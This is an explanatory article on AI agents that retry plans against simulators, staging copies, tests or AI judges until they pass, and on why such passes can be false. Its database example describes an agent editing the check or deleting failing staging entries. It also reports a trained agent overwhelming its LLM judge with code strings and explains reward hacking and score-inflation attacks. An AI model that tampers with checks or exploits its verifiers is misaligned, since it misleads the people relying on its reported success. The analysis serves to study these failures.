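# Agents that revise a plan until a simulated preview passes

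## What a preview loop is and how a plan can pass it and still fail

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, calling online services, configuring machines or moving a robot. Some of these actions are expensive or permanent, so developers often let the agent test a plan first. A *preview* is any stand-in for real execution that an agent can query before it acts.

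In a *preview loop*, the agent proposes a plan, runs it in the preview, reads the result and revises the plan. It repeats these steps until the plan passes or the agent runs out of attempts or time. After a pass, the agent carries out the plan for real.

Mistakes inside a preview do little harm, and researchers have measured gains from previews on some tasks. The weakness is that the loop discards every plan that fails the preview and stops at the one that passes, even though the preview can be wrong. A *false pass* is a plan that passes the preview and fails in reality. The *preview gap* is the difference between a plan's score in the preview and its performance in reality or on a separate check.

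*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop for industrial plants, where a language model suggests how to recover from a fault such as a leak or a blocked pipe. At each attempt, the model receives a prompt containing the state of the plant, the detected fault, relevant engineering knowledge, and a history *h* of the reasons for earlier rejections. It proposes an action, and an external validator accepts or rejects it. If the validator rejects the action, the reason is added to *h* and the model tries again. If the budget runs out, a conventional safety system takes control. The loop differs from simple trial and error because the model uses *h*, so its fifth proposal depends on what the validator returned for the first four.

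### Two published systems

In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) built a preview loop for agents that use software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. While planning, the agent calls no real tools. It generates a tool call, and a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what state follows from an action, returns a simulated response. The agent updates its record of the situation with that response, generates the next call and revises the plan. It repeats this until it has a plan that looks viable or reaches the step limit. A selection step then picks the best plan from everything the agent has simulated, and the agent runs that plan on the real tools.

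During planning, no independent test checks whether the plan is correct. The simulated response doesn't need to have the format of a real one and can be a summary of what would probably happen. In some of Ganapavarapu and Patel's configurations, the same language model, gpt-oss-120b, served as both planner and world model, so the same mistake about how a tool behaves could appear in both the plan and its preview.

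GraphCue has a firmer pass criterion. In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) used it to configure software-defined networks, in which programs control how devices forward traffic. A verifier builds the target network inside a container (an isolated software environment), applies the candidate configuration and runs its checks. It returns a flag *b*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a report on the state of the interfaces, the connections between neighbouring devices, addresses and names, and whether selected endpoints can reach each other. The agent turns each reported failure into an instruction for the next attempt, such as to attach a missing interface. The loop stops at the first *b* = 1. Otherwise, it ends after 20 attempts or at a time limit and returns the best attempt.

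On 628 test cases, GraphCue's pass rate was 54.0% after five attempts and 88.2% after twenty, so more than a third of the passes took more than five attempts. A pass here means that the verifier accepted the configuration. Qi and colleagues report no second check of the accepted configurations, so the share of false passes is unknown.

Other developers have built the same cycle into products and prototypes. In a system card addendum, OpenAI (2025) described training codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent that builds engineering simulations, applies the cycle to each step of a plan and commits the step only when its checks succeed. The agent can also ask the engineer questions.

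### What previews leave out

A physics simulator computes from equations how objects or substances behave. For process plants, Vyas and colleagues recommend a "digital twin", which copies the plant's current state, applies the proposed action and calculates what follows. They compare it with a faster symbolic check, which only confirms, for example, that the named valve exists and that the next operating mode is reachable. The symbolic check would accept a temperature target that the cooling system cannot reach, and the twin would reject it. But the twin covers only the physics that engineers have put into it, which may not include a worn seal. Because simulation is slow, an agent can make only a few attempts against the twin, while it can make many against the symbolic check, which misses more problems.

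World models replace the equations with learned predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models that predict text, such as the next web page or a tool's reply. In highly structured environments, trained models predict a single step with about 99% accuracy, but errors compound. If each step were independently 99% reliable, the preview of a thirty-step plan would be free of errors only about 74% of the time. Accuracy also falls when an agent reaches states that the training data did not cover, and current language models often fail to predict cascading side effects inside an organisation's systems. The survey also cites a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants, in which many of the simulators were too polite and forgiving. A plan that depends on a customer's patience may therefore do well in such a preview.

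A sandbox copy runs the real software on copied data. *Database Testing*, a page in the software company GitLab's handbook, describes how its engineers keep an up-to-date replica of the production database and make short-lived clones of it, where they can run a database change in full without missing any records. The replica serves no production traffic, so a rehearsal there does not by itself reproduce thousands of customers writing to the same tables at once. Less faithful copies miss more problems, and Postgres.ai, which has a commercial interest because it sells cloning software, lists the usual consequences in *database migration testing*: locks that block other queries for too long, timeouts that leave a database half converted, and unexpected values that lead to lost data.

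In a dry run, a program reports what it would change without changing anything. Ansible, a widely used tool for configuring servers, calls its dry run check mode. Ansible's *Validating tasks* explains that check mode produces no output for tasks whose conditions depend on the results of earlier tasks, or for modules that do not support it. An agent that treats missing output as a pass will therefore approve steps that were never previewed.

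Test suites, finally, check a program or an agent's work only against conditions that someone has written down, and those conditions often omit side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined the automatic checks of two benchmarks for agents that do office and app tasks. In every confirmed case of a wrongly accepted result, the checks tested for what the task requested but missed a change that it had not requested.

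### A database migration and four ways to pass

An invented example helps distinguish several kinds of pass. An online shop stores its customers' phone numbers as free text and wants them in a standard format. An agent has to write a script that converts every number, saves it in a new column and deletes the old one. The live database holds 500,000 customer records, but the agent previews the script on a staging copy that holds only 480,000. The missing 20,000 records belong to customers of a firm the shop once bought, and many of their phone fields contain two numbers or an extension. The preview passes if the script finishes without an error, no customer record disappears, and every old phone entry has a value in the new column.

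Suppose the agent writes a script that converts the formats it recognises and carries every other entry over unchanged, flagged for later review. The script passes on staging and also works on the live data, including unusual records the agent never saw, so the pass correctly indicated that the script would work.

Now suppose the script keeps the first ten digits of each entry and drops the rest. Every number on staging happens to have ten digits, so the script passes at the first attempt. On the live database, it cuts off extensions and second numbers. Feedback from the preview did not lead the agent to this plan. The plan passed by luck, because staging lacked the records that would have exposed the error. The chance of ending with such a plan depends on how often a bad plan passes the preview and how many plans the agent tries.

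Feedback can also turn a good plan into a bad one. The agent's first draft might include a routine that looks up number formats for the acquired firm's customers in an old table. If the staging copy lacks that table, the rehearsal stops with an error. The agent then removes the routine and reruns the script, which passes. Each step was a sensible response to the feedback, but the agent has fitted the plan to a gap in the staging copy by removing the one part of the script needed for the live data.

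*Tampering* means changing or deceiving the preview or its scorer. Suppose the rehearsal fails because 300 entries have no value in the new column. The agent tampers if it deletes those 300 entries from the old column on staging or edits the check to ignore empty values. The lucky script and the script without the special routine leave the preview untouched. They are *exploits*, plans whose preview score depends on a fault in the preview, whether or not the agent meant to use the fault.

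All four scripts pass the preview, but they need largely different fixes. More complete data would expose the ten-digit script and would have kept the special routine in place. It would not stop an agent that can edit the check. GitLab's *KR Database Team*, a review of database changes that developers had to reverse, lists bringing staging closer to production as a promising solution.

*Don't Read the Log* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that generate video clips and repair them until a judge, itself an AI model, accepts them. The judge saw frames from the clip and the agent's log. In 36 episodes that began with a clip known to be faulty, the judge accepted some of the clips before the agent had repaired anything, and a larger judge still accepted a quarter of them. The log contained no claim that anyone had verified the clip, but a plan and a successful tool status were enough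 for the judge to accept it. The agent had not tried to deceive anyone.

*Gaia2* (2026) reports a case in which training feedback led an agent to exploit its verifier. The automatic verifier supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. These overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, and the verifier accepted failed attempts. This borders on tampering, since the strings acted on the judge and contributed nothing to the task, but repeated scoring is enough to produce them without any plan to deceive.

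### Goodhart's law

Economists and computer scientists describe this family of failures with Goodhart's law, which holds that optimising a proxy for a goal tends to break down the statistical relationship between the two. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

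In a preview loop, the proxy is the preview's score and the goal is success in reality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, modelled selection as a threshold that leaves only states scoring at least *c* on the proxy, just as a pass mark leaves only plans that score high enough. They described several mechanisms, three of which fit the shop's database. First, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, as with the lucky ten-digit script. Second, selection can push towards conditions where the proxy and the goal are no longer related as they were, as when the agent strips its script down to what the staging copy supports. The third is tampering, in which someone sets the proxy directly without affecting the goal.

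The law describes a tendency, and how much harm it does depends on the preview's errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* the discrepancy, and study what happens to *G* as the required score *m* rises. If both follow a joint normal distribution and *G* varies more than *ξ*, the expected value of *G* grows in proportion to *m*:

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

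Here *a* is the variance of *G*, *b* is the variance of *ξ*, and *c* is their covariance (not the pass mark in this formula). With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, two thirds of a very high score comes from *G*. The correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero among the top scorers, but harder selection still helps, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Harder selection hurts in their other example, where the discrepancy is occasionally enormous and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The expected value of *G* then falls towards zero as *m* rises.

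A preview with small, scattered errors resembles the benign case. A preview that leaves something out, such as 20,000 records, is more worrying, because a plan can pass fully as a result of the omission. The comparison is loose, since a preview loop usually keeps its pass mark fixed and increases the number of attempts. Experiments support the general pattern. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers true performance.

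### When the real action cannot be undone

A false pass does limited harm if the agent can notice the failure and try again, because the real run then serves as another test. But the shop's script deletes the old column, and once it has run on the live database, no later revision of the script can recover the extensions and second numbers. A backup helps only in part, since restoring last night's copy would also erase today's orders.

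MCP-Cosmos has an optional step in which the agent adjusts its plan after a real tool call fails. Ganapavarapu and Patel left this step out of their tests because of its cost, and they leave write operations and destructive tools to future work. Even with the step, the agent would respond only to failures that produce an error. The ten-digit script would finish on the live database without an error, and the shop might learn of the loss weeks later, when someone tried to call a customer. A person's last chance to prevent such a loss is after the preview passes and before the agent acts.

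Four kinds of evidence help show how much to trust a pass. Theory can establish what follows from assumptions about the preview's errors, but not how often real previews meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments can measure the effect of changing the number of revisions or the quality of the preview, but only within the tasks the researchers chose. Case reports prove that a failure can happen without measuring its rate. Tests of safeguards measure how much a remedy reduces the failures that the testers thought to include.

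## Theory: why trying until something passes selects for wrong plans

In the simplest preview loop, the agent draws a plan, previews it and, if it fails, draws a new one without using feedback from the failure. This agent cannot learn to exploit the preview's weaknesses. It still delivers false passes, which are wrong plans that pass the preview, at a rate that elementary probability predicts.

### Retrying without feedback

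Suppose every attempt at a task has the same three possible outcomes. With probability *a*, the plan is right and passes. With probability *b*, it is wrong but passes. Otherwise it fails, and the agent tries again until a plan passes or it has made *K* attempts.

A false pass arrives on attempt *k* if the first *k* − 1 attempts fail and the next plan is wrong but passes. The probability of that is (1 − *a* − *b*)ᵏ⁻¹ · *b*. Adding up the first *K* attempts gives

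P(false pass within *K* attempts) = [*b* / (*a* + *b*)] · [1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᴷ]

The factor on the right is the probability that any plan passes within the budget. Dividing by it leaves *b*/(*a* + *b*), the probability that a pass is false, which does not depend on *K*. If *a* and *b* are known, a pass on the fiftieth attempt is exactly as likely to be false as a pass on the first. A larger budget still produces more false passes, because the loop ends in a pass more often and the same share of those passes is false.

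The share of passes that are false depends on how large *b* is relative to *a*. If a preview wrongly accepts 2% of all attempts, and the agent produces a right plan that passes on another 20%, about one pass in eleven is false. If right plans pass on only 0.5% of attempts, the same preview gives four false passes in five. The same thing happens in screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even with an accurate test, because so few of the people tested are ill.

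### Why late passes deserve less trust

A real workload mixes easy and hard tasks, and the agent often cannot tell which kind it has. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with *a* = 0.20, and half are hard, with *a* = 0.005, while *b* = 0.02 for both. Averaged over both kinds, the first attempt has a 0.1025 probability of producing a right plan that passes and a 0.02 probability of producing a false pass. A pass on the first attempt is therefore false about 16% of the time.

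About 8% of easy tasks (0.78¹⁰) reach the eleventh attempt, compared with about 78% of hard tasks (0.975¹⁰). Roughly nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, and a pass on the eleventh attempt is false about 46% of the time. As the loop continues, the share of passes that are false approaches 80%, the rate for hard tasks alone.

| Attempt | Chance that a pass on this attempt is false | Tasks with a right plan so far | Tasks with a false pass so far |
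|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 24% | 34% | 8% |
| 10 | 42% | 44% | 13% |
| 20 | 72% | 49% | 20% |
| 100 | 80% | 55% | 41% |

Between the twentieth attempt and the hundredth, the agent gets about another 6% of the tasks right and delivers false passes on another 21%. This happens because early passes remove the easy tasks. Right plans are rare on the remaining tasks, but wrong plans pass as often as before. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent intends to cheat or even remembers earlier attempts.

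The number of attempts is therefore evidence about the plan, and a person who learns only that the plan passed lacks that evidence. In tests of GraphCue, the network configuration agent, more than a third of the passes took more than five attempts. If its tasks vary similarly in difficulty, those late passes need closer checking than the early ones. But GraphCue uses feedback, so the model fits it only loosely.

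The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose a right plan has a value of 1, a false pass has a value of −*c*, and giving up or handing the task to a person has a value of 0. Another attempt is worth making only if the chance that a pass would be false is below 1/(1 + *c*). If a false pass does as much harm as a right plan does good, the limit is 50%, and the agent in the example should stop after twelve attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the limit is 20%, and the agent should stop after three, when about 70% of the tasks still have no passing plan. If a false pass does more than about five times as much harm as a right plan does good, the agent should not start, even if computing time is free.

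To apply this rule, someone has to estimate *b*. The preview can't supply the estimate because it records every false pass as a success, so the estimate has to come from checking a sample of passing plans by another method.

### Measurements on programming tasks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early and thorough study of this problem. It examines language models that write short programs and retry until one passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the program's output. Other researchers had hoped that a cheap, weak model could match an expensive one if it tried often enough.

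Stroebl and colleagues showed that even with an unlimited budget, the weak model's accuracy can rise only to the share of its passing programs that are right. If a strong model is right more often than that on a single attempt, the weak model can never match it. This limit disappears only if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Proof checkers, which verify a formal mathematical proof step by step, come close, but most fields have nothing comparable. Wrongly rejecting good programs matters less, because the model can try again.

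To measure the ceiling, the researchers used two collections of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a limited set of tests, which served as the preview. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many hidden tests for the same tasks. These served as the held-out check, which the model could not query while retrying. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+, then ran the programs that had passed the original tests against the extended ones.

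The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more of its passing programs failed the hidden tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. One such task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The ten-digit script similarly passed because the staging copy lacked longer phone entries.

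Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty between 0 and 8 for a false pass, and calculated the average score for every budget up to 200 attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best budget was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best budget was zero. They attributed the fall in average score at larger budgets to the same cause as in the worked example. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, and late attempts went almost entirely to the hard ones. The false-pass rate rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so much larger budgets were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain this difference.

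They also fitted a model with easy and hard tasks to their data. In the fit for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks were easy. Llama solved those 87% of the time and the hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests caught three quarters of its wrong programs. With these values, a pass is false about 16% of the time on the first attempt, about 42% on the second and about 58% on the third. The share of false passes rises much faster than in the invented example because about 90% of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, compared with 22% there. The later attempts therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks.

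These results come from short exercises given to models from 2024 and earlier, and the percentages do not carry over to current systems. A more capable model has a higher *a* on the same tasks, which makes its passes more reliable, but people also give more capable models harder work. The ceiling still applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, because it follows from the algebra. The experiments also used tests written by people and started each attempt afresh, whereas in many real loops agents write their own tests and build on earlier attempts. An agent that reads its failures can improve much faster than one that retries blindly.

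### The optimizer's curse

Many previews return a score instead of a verdict, such as the predicted cost of a delivery route or the predicted speed of a robot. The agent then tries several plans and keeps the one with the best score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this situation for organisations that rank their options by estimated value. The curse is that the option with the best estimate tends to be worse than that estimate.

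The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example with three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three is the one with the highest error, and it averages 0.85. Since the chosen alternative is worth zero, whoever picks it is disappointed by 0.85 on average.

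The largest error in a plan's favor tends to grow as more candidates are tried. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, its expected size is 1.54 standard deviations for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000. Suppose a preview predicts how long a job will take, and its errors have a standard deviation of one hour. The best-looking of 1,000 equally good schedules will then appear, on average, more than three hours faster than it is. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds less to this error than the one before, but the error keeps growing without limit.

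The direction of the bias does not depend on assuming a normal distribution. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the highest of the average estimates. Researchers who work on robot simulators call the same effect simulation optimization bias.

The size of the disappointment depends on how much the plans really differ. If one plan is far better than the others, it usually wins on merit, and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler's original figures for this effect contained a simulation error, but they reported in a correction (2007) that the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move apart. They recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before comparing them, which is related to the cautious scoring some planning agents use.

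### Errors that rerunning does not remove

The obvious answer to a lucky score is to run the preview again. This works against noise, meaning errors that change from run to run. It fails against an error that belongs to the simulator itself. Write the score of a plan as

score = *V* + *B* + *ε*

where *V* is the plan's true value, *B* is the simulator's persistent error for that plan and *ε* is the noise of a single run. Averaging *m* runs shrinks the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √*m* and leaves *B* as it was. A simulator that underestimates the friction of a certain floor makes the same mistake every time the same robot crosses it.

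Suppose an agent chooses among 100 equally good plans, and *B* and *ε* each have a standard deviation of 1 across the plans. With one run per plan, the winner's score is too high by about 3.5 on average. With 100 runs per plan, it is still too high by about 2.5. Averaging has removed nearly all the noise, so the agent now picks the plan that benefits most from the simulator's faults.

Pass/fail previews behave the same way. If random timing lets a wrong plan pass one run in fifty, requiring two independent passes cuts its chance of passing to one in 2,500. But the phone number script passes because staging lacks 20,000 records, so it will pass there every time. Running it on a second clone of the same staging database adds no information about those records, so a useful second check has to have different faults from the first.

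*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines how large an illusory gain a persistent error can create. It studies methods that use past data to decide, for instance, which customer should get a discount or which treatment a patient should receive. Past data show only what happened under the decisions people actually made, so researchers fit a model to predict what would have happened under others. They then look for the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, and often use a model of the same kind to estimate the gain. The model plays the same role as a learned world model in a preview loop. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such methods, 53 relied on this kind of model-based evaluation.

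Bastani and colleagues tested the practice on the problem of matching refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built a simulated population that resembled the real one but in which no way of assigning people could do better than chance. The model-based evaluation still produced stable estimated gains in employment of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The test shows that the evaluation would have produced similar figures without any real gain, though it does not prove that the published gains were illusory. After seeing the critique, the developers of one matching algorithm produced estimates that do not depend on such a model, to establish its gains more rigorously.

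Researchers usually guard against selection effects by splitting their data. They choose decisions with a model trained on one half and estimate the gain with a model trained on the other, so that lucky noise in the first half does not inflate the estimate. Bastani and colleagues show that this protects against noise only. Suppose the output of a chemical process rises with temperature up to 80 degrees and then collapses, and nearly all past data come from between 60 and 80 degrees. A straight line fits those data very well, and an optimiser using it will choose the highest temperature the plant allows. A second line, fitted to the other half of the data, will also predict the highest output there. Even a million more measurements between 60 and 80 degrees would change neither line much.

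More flexible models avoid the straight line's error but can introduce another bias. To keep these models from fitting noise, designers pull their predictions towards cautious values where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which this pull alone produces a large, spurious gain, even though the model fits past data well and could represent the true relationship. The bias is small for the kinds of decisions people made in the past and larger for the unusual ones the optimiser tends to choose.

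Agents that plan with a learned world model face the same difficulty. A second world model trained on the same records may make the same prediction as the first because both have the same error. When past decisions were made at random with known probabilities, Bastani and colleagues prefer an estimate that uses only the cases where the actual decision matched the proposed one. This estimate is noisier, but it is based on observed outcomes.

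### When more search makes the real result worse

An inflated preview score is not always harmful, because the chosen plan may still be better than any the agent would have found with less searching. Whether it is better depends on how the preview's errors are distributed and how they relate to the plans' true value.

If all the plans are equally good, more search raises the chosen plan's score but not its true value. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, the chosen plan's true value is on average half its score. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so both the preview gap and the true value roughly double. This is a version of the case that Majka and El-Mhamdi call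 benign. The agent loses only computing time by searching further, as long as nobody relies on the score itself.

That changes if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares the two situations mathematically. It treats the score as true value plus error and examines the average true value of plans that score above a threshold *t*. An agent that accepts the first plan above *t* gets this value on average, and a higher *t* means that it has to try more plans.

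Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the average true value of the accepted plans eventually falls back to that of a plan chosen at random. The proof assumes that errors are independent of true values, that true values have a finite average and that extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. A very high score can come from an excellent plan, a huge error or some of both. When huge errors are by far the most common cause, a very high score is a sign that the preview was badly wrong and carries almost no information about the plan. The agent then does no worse than if it had not searched, but worse than if it had searched a little.

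They prove the opposite for errors that are sufficiently *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare faster than any exponential curve falls. If errors are again independent of true values and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

An agent might try to avoid selecting wrong plans by staying close to the plans it would normally propose. When developers train language models with a reward, they similarly penalise the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it began. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose an agent behaves normally almost all the time but, with probability *c*/*t*, picks a plan with a score above *t*. These rare choices add at least about *c* to its average score. As *t* grows, the divergence and its penalty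 shrink towards zero, but the average score stays inflated. The proof shows that such behaviour exists and scores well, but not whether training would lead to it.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers. They tested only one of them on text that another language model had written, and its scores looked close to normal, with no sign of heavy tails. On random strings of text, the same reward model's results were ambiguous but consistent with light tails. These tests are weak evidence about other kinds of preview. A physics simulator that occasionally computes an absurdly high speed for a moving part could produce scores with far heavier tails than a reward model's.

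Light tails are not enough for safety either. Other researchers had already found that true quality declines when an agent optimises hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true values are not independent, so the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad. They give an example in which errors are normally distributed and average zero for plans of every quality, but only mediocre plans have errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre plans, and the average true value stops rising.

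Exploits are an obvious source of such dependence. Suppose that 5% of the plans an agent can think of are exploits, which are worthless in reality but score higher than any honest plan. Suppose also that an honest plan's true value equals its rank in the preview, from 0 for the lowest to 0.95 for the highest. A plan drawn at random is then worth 0.45 on average, and the best-scoring of four plans is worth 0.62. With more plans, the top score keeps rising towards its maximum, but the value of the chosen plan falls to 0.52 with ten plans and 0.07 with fifty, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an exploit. From fourteen plans onwards, the agent would do better to take its first idea without a preview.

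*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the peak in this example the *hacking threshold*. Beyond this strength of search, the score still improves but the expected true reward falls. The paper studies several ways of selecting answers from a language model, including "best-of-*n*", in which the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The main theorem is that, as the search becomes stronger, the expected true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

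The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, the ratio of an answer's chance of selection under a stronger search to its chance under a weaker one must increase with the answer's score. Second, the rate at which the logarithm of the selection probability changes as the search gets stronger must be continuous and increase with the score. Best-of-*n* satisfies both conditions when the score is the answer's percentile. Third, the true reward must be bounded and nonnegative.

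Khalaf and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows four patterns: the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on whether true quality increases or decreases with the score at each end of the scale. A rise followed by a fall should be expected when higher scores mean better answers at the bottom of the scale but worse ones at the top, as happens when many of the highest-scoring answers are exploits.

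The theorem as Khalaf and colleagues state it is also too broad. Suppose that the lower half of the plans by score are useless, the next 40% work, the next 9.9% exploit the preview but do not work, and the top 0.1% work. The highest-scoring plan then works about 61% of the time when it is chosen from three plans, about 5% when chosen from 45, and about 63% when chosen from 1,000. This case meets the stated assumptions, yet the success rate rises, falls and then rises again as the number of plans grows. A single turning point is certain only if true quality, plotted against the score, turns at most once. That is plausible for many previews, but it needs checking.

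Khalaf and colleagues tested the theorem by generating 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversing the relationship between score and true reward for the highest-scoring answers. As *n* grew, the true reward of the best-of-*n* answer rose and then fell, as the theorem describes. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection rule, which sometimes keeps an answer with a lower score, achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50. They then repeated the test with small reward models trained on the preferences of an established one, whose judgement they treated as the truth. In some of these runs, true reward also peaked and then declined. Where the small model disagreed with the established one throughout, the best policy was to pick an answer at random.

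The hacking threshold cannot be found from the preview's scores alone, because they rise on both sides of it. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for locating it, needs a sample of answers with both preview scores and true rewards. If an agent's real actions are irreversible, those true rewards must come from a held-out check or a person's judgement, and they must cover the high-scoring plans that a long search would select.

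## Theory: what the agent learns about the simulator from its feedback

An agent that retries blindly gets a false pass only by chance, but one that revises can move towards wrong plans that pass, because it learns about the preview as well as the plan from each report. For example, the shop's agent dropped its special phone number routine after learning from an error message that the staging copy lacked a table. Choosing the next plan based on earlier preview results is called *adaptive querying*, and it makes the usual statistics of testing unreliable.

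Those statistics assume that the plan existed before anyone looked at the test cases. Suppose an agent writes rules that mark a company's incoming emails as urgent or not urgent. The preview runs each version of the rules on the same 500 randomly selected past emails, for which staff have recorded the right answers. If the agent wrote the rules without information about those emails, the score is probably close to the share of all emails the rules would mark correctly. Once the agent changes the rules in response to earlier scores, the rules depend on those particular emails, and the usual guarantee no longer applies.

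Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). They asked how many questions an analyst can ask of one sample, each depending on the earlier answers, before the answers stop reflecting the wider population. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If the questions are adaptive and the answers are exact sample averages, it can grow in proportion to the number of questions, which is no better than drawing a fresh sample for each one. A single adaptive question can be enough to produce a misleading answer. The analyst asks many fixed questions, reconstructs most of the sample from the answers, and then asks a question for which that sample is badly misleading.

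### Counting the plans a loop can end with

For a plan fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the preview gap, which is the difference between the plan's score on *n* random cases and its true success rate. The probability that this gap exceeds *ε* is at most 2·exp(−2*nε*²). With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points.

A loop can end with any of several plans, and nobody knows beforehand which it will be. The *union bound* deals with this by adding up the probability of a misleading score for every plan the loop could end with. If there are *M* such plans, the total is at most 2*M*·exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

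*ε* = √[ln(40*M*) / (2*n*)]

The feedback determines *M*. Suppose the agent has 100 attempts, and the loop returns only "fail" until a plan passes. Every reply before the pass is the same, so the agent tries the same sequence of plans whatever the test cases are. The test cases affect only where the sequence stops, so there are 100 possible final plans.

If each reply also includes one bit that can take either value, such as whether the latest version scored above or below half, the agent can respond differently to each. There are then two possible plans after one reply, four after two, and 2¹⁰⁰ after a hundred.

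| Feedback over 100 attempts | Possible final plans | Largest gap with 500 cases | Cases needed for a 9-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one plan fixed in advance) | 1 | 6 points | about 220 |
| "Fail" until "pass" | 100 | 9 points | 500 |
| One free bit per reply | 2¹⁰⁰ | 27 points | about 4,400 |
| Ten free bits per reply | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 83 points | about 42,000 |

If the final plan scores 95% in the preview, its true success rate is at least about 86% with bare pass/fail replies and at least about 68% with one free bit per reply. An ordinary error report can carry far more than ten bits, which are enough to distinguish only about a thousand messages.

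A stricter pass mark tightens these limits. If a plan must get all 500 cases right, a similar calculation puts its true failure rate at no more than 1.5% when replies are only pass or fail, and no more than 13.5% when each reply carries one free bit.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent random draws from the situations in which the plan will actually be used. It also assumes that the agent learns about the cases only through the replies, not from log files, its training data or an earlier project. The limit on attempts must be set in advance, and each case must have a score between 0 and 1. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same bound to AI agents that do machine learning research. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases an acceptance rule for self-improving agents on a similar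 count. The bound is a worst case, and the gap may be much smaller for a typical agent.

### How one bit per reply adds up

A simple attack can inflate a score using one bit of feedback per submission. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe it in *The Ladder* for machine learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps every submission that got at least half of them right, and takes a majority vote among those it kept. The kept submissions match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. After *k* submissions on *n* questions, the vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*).

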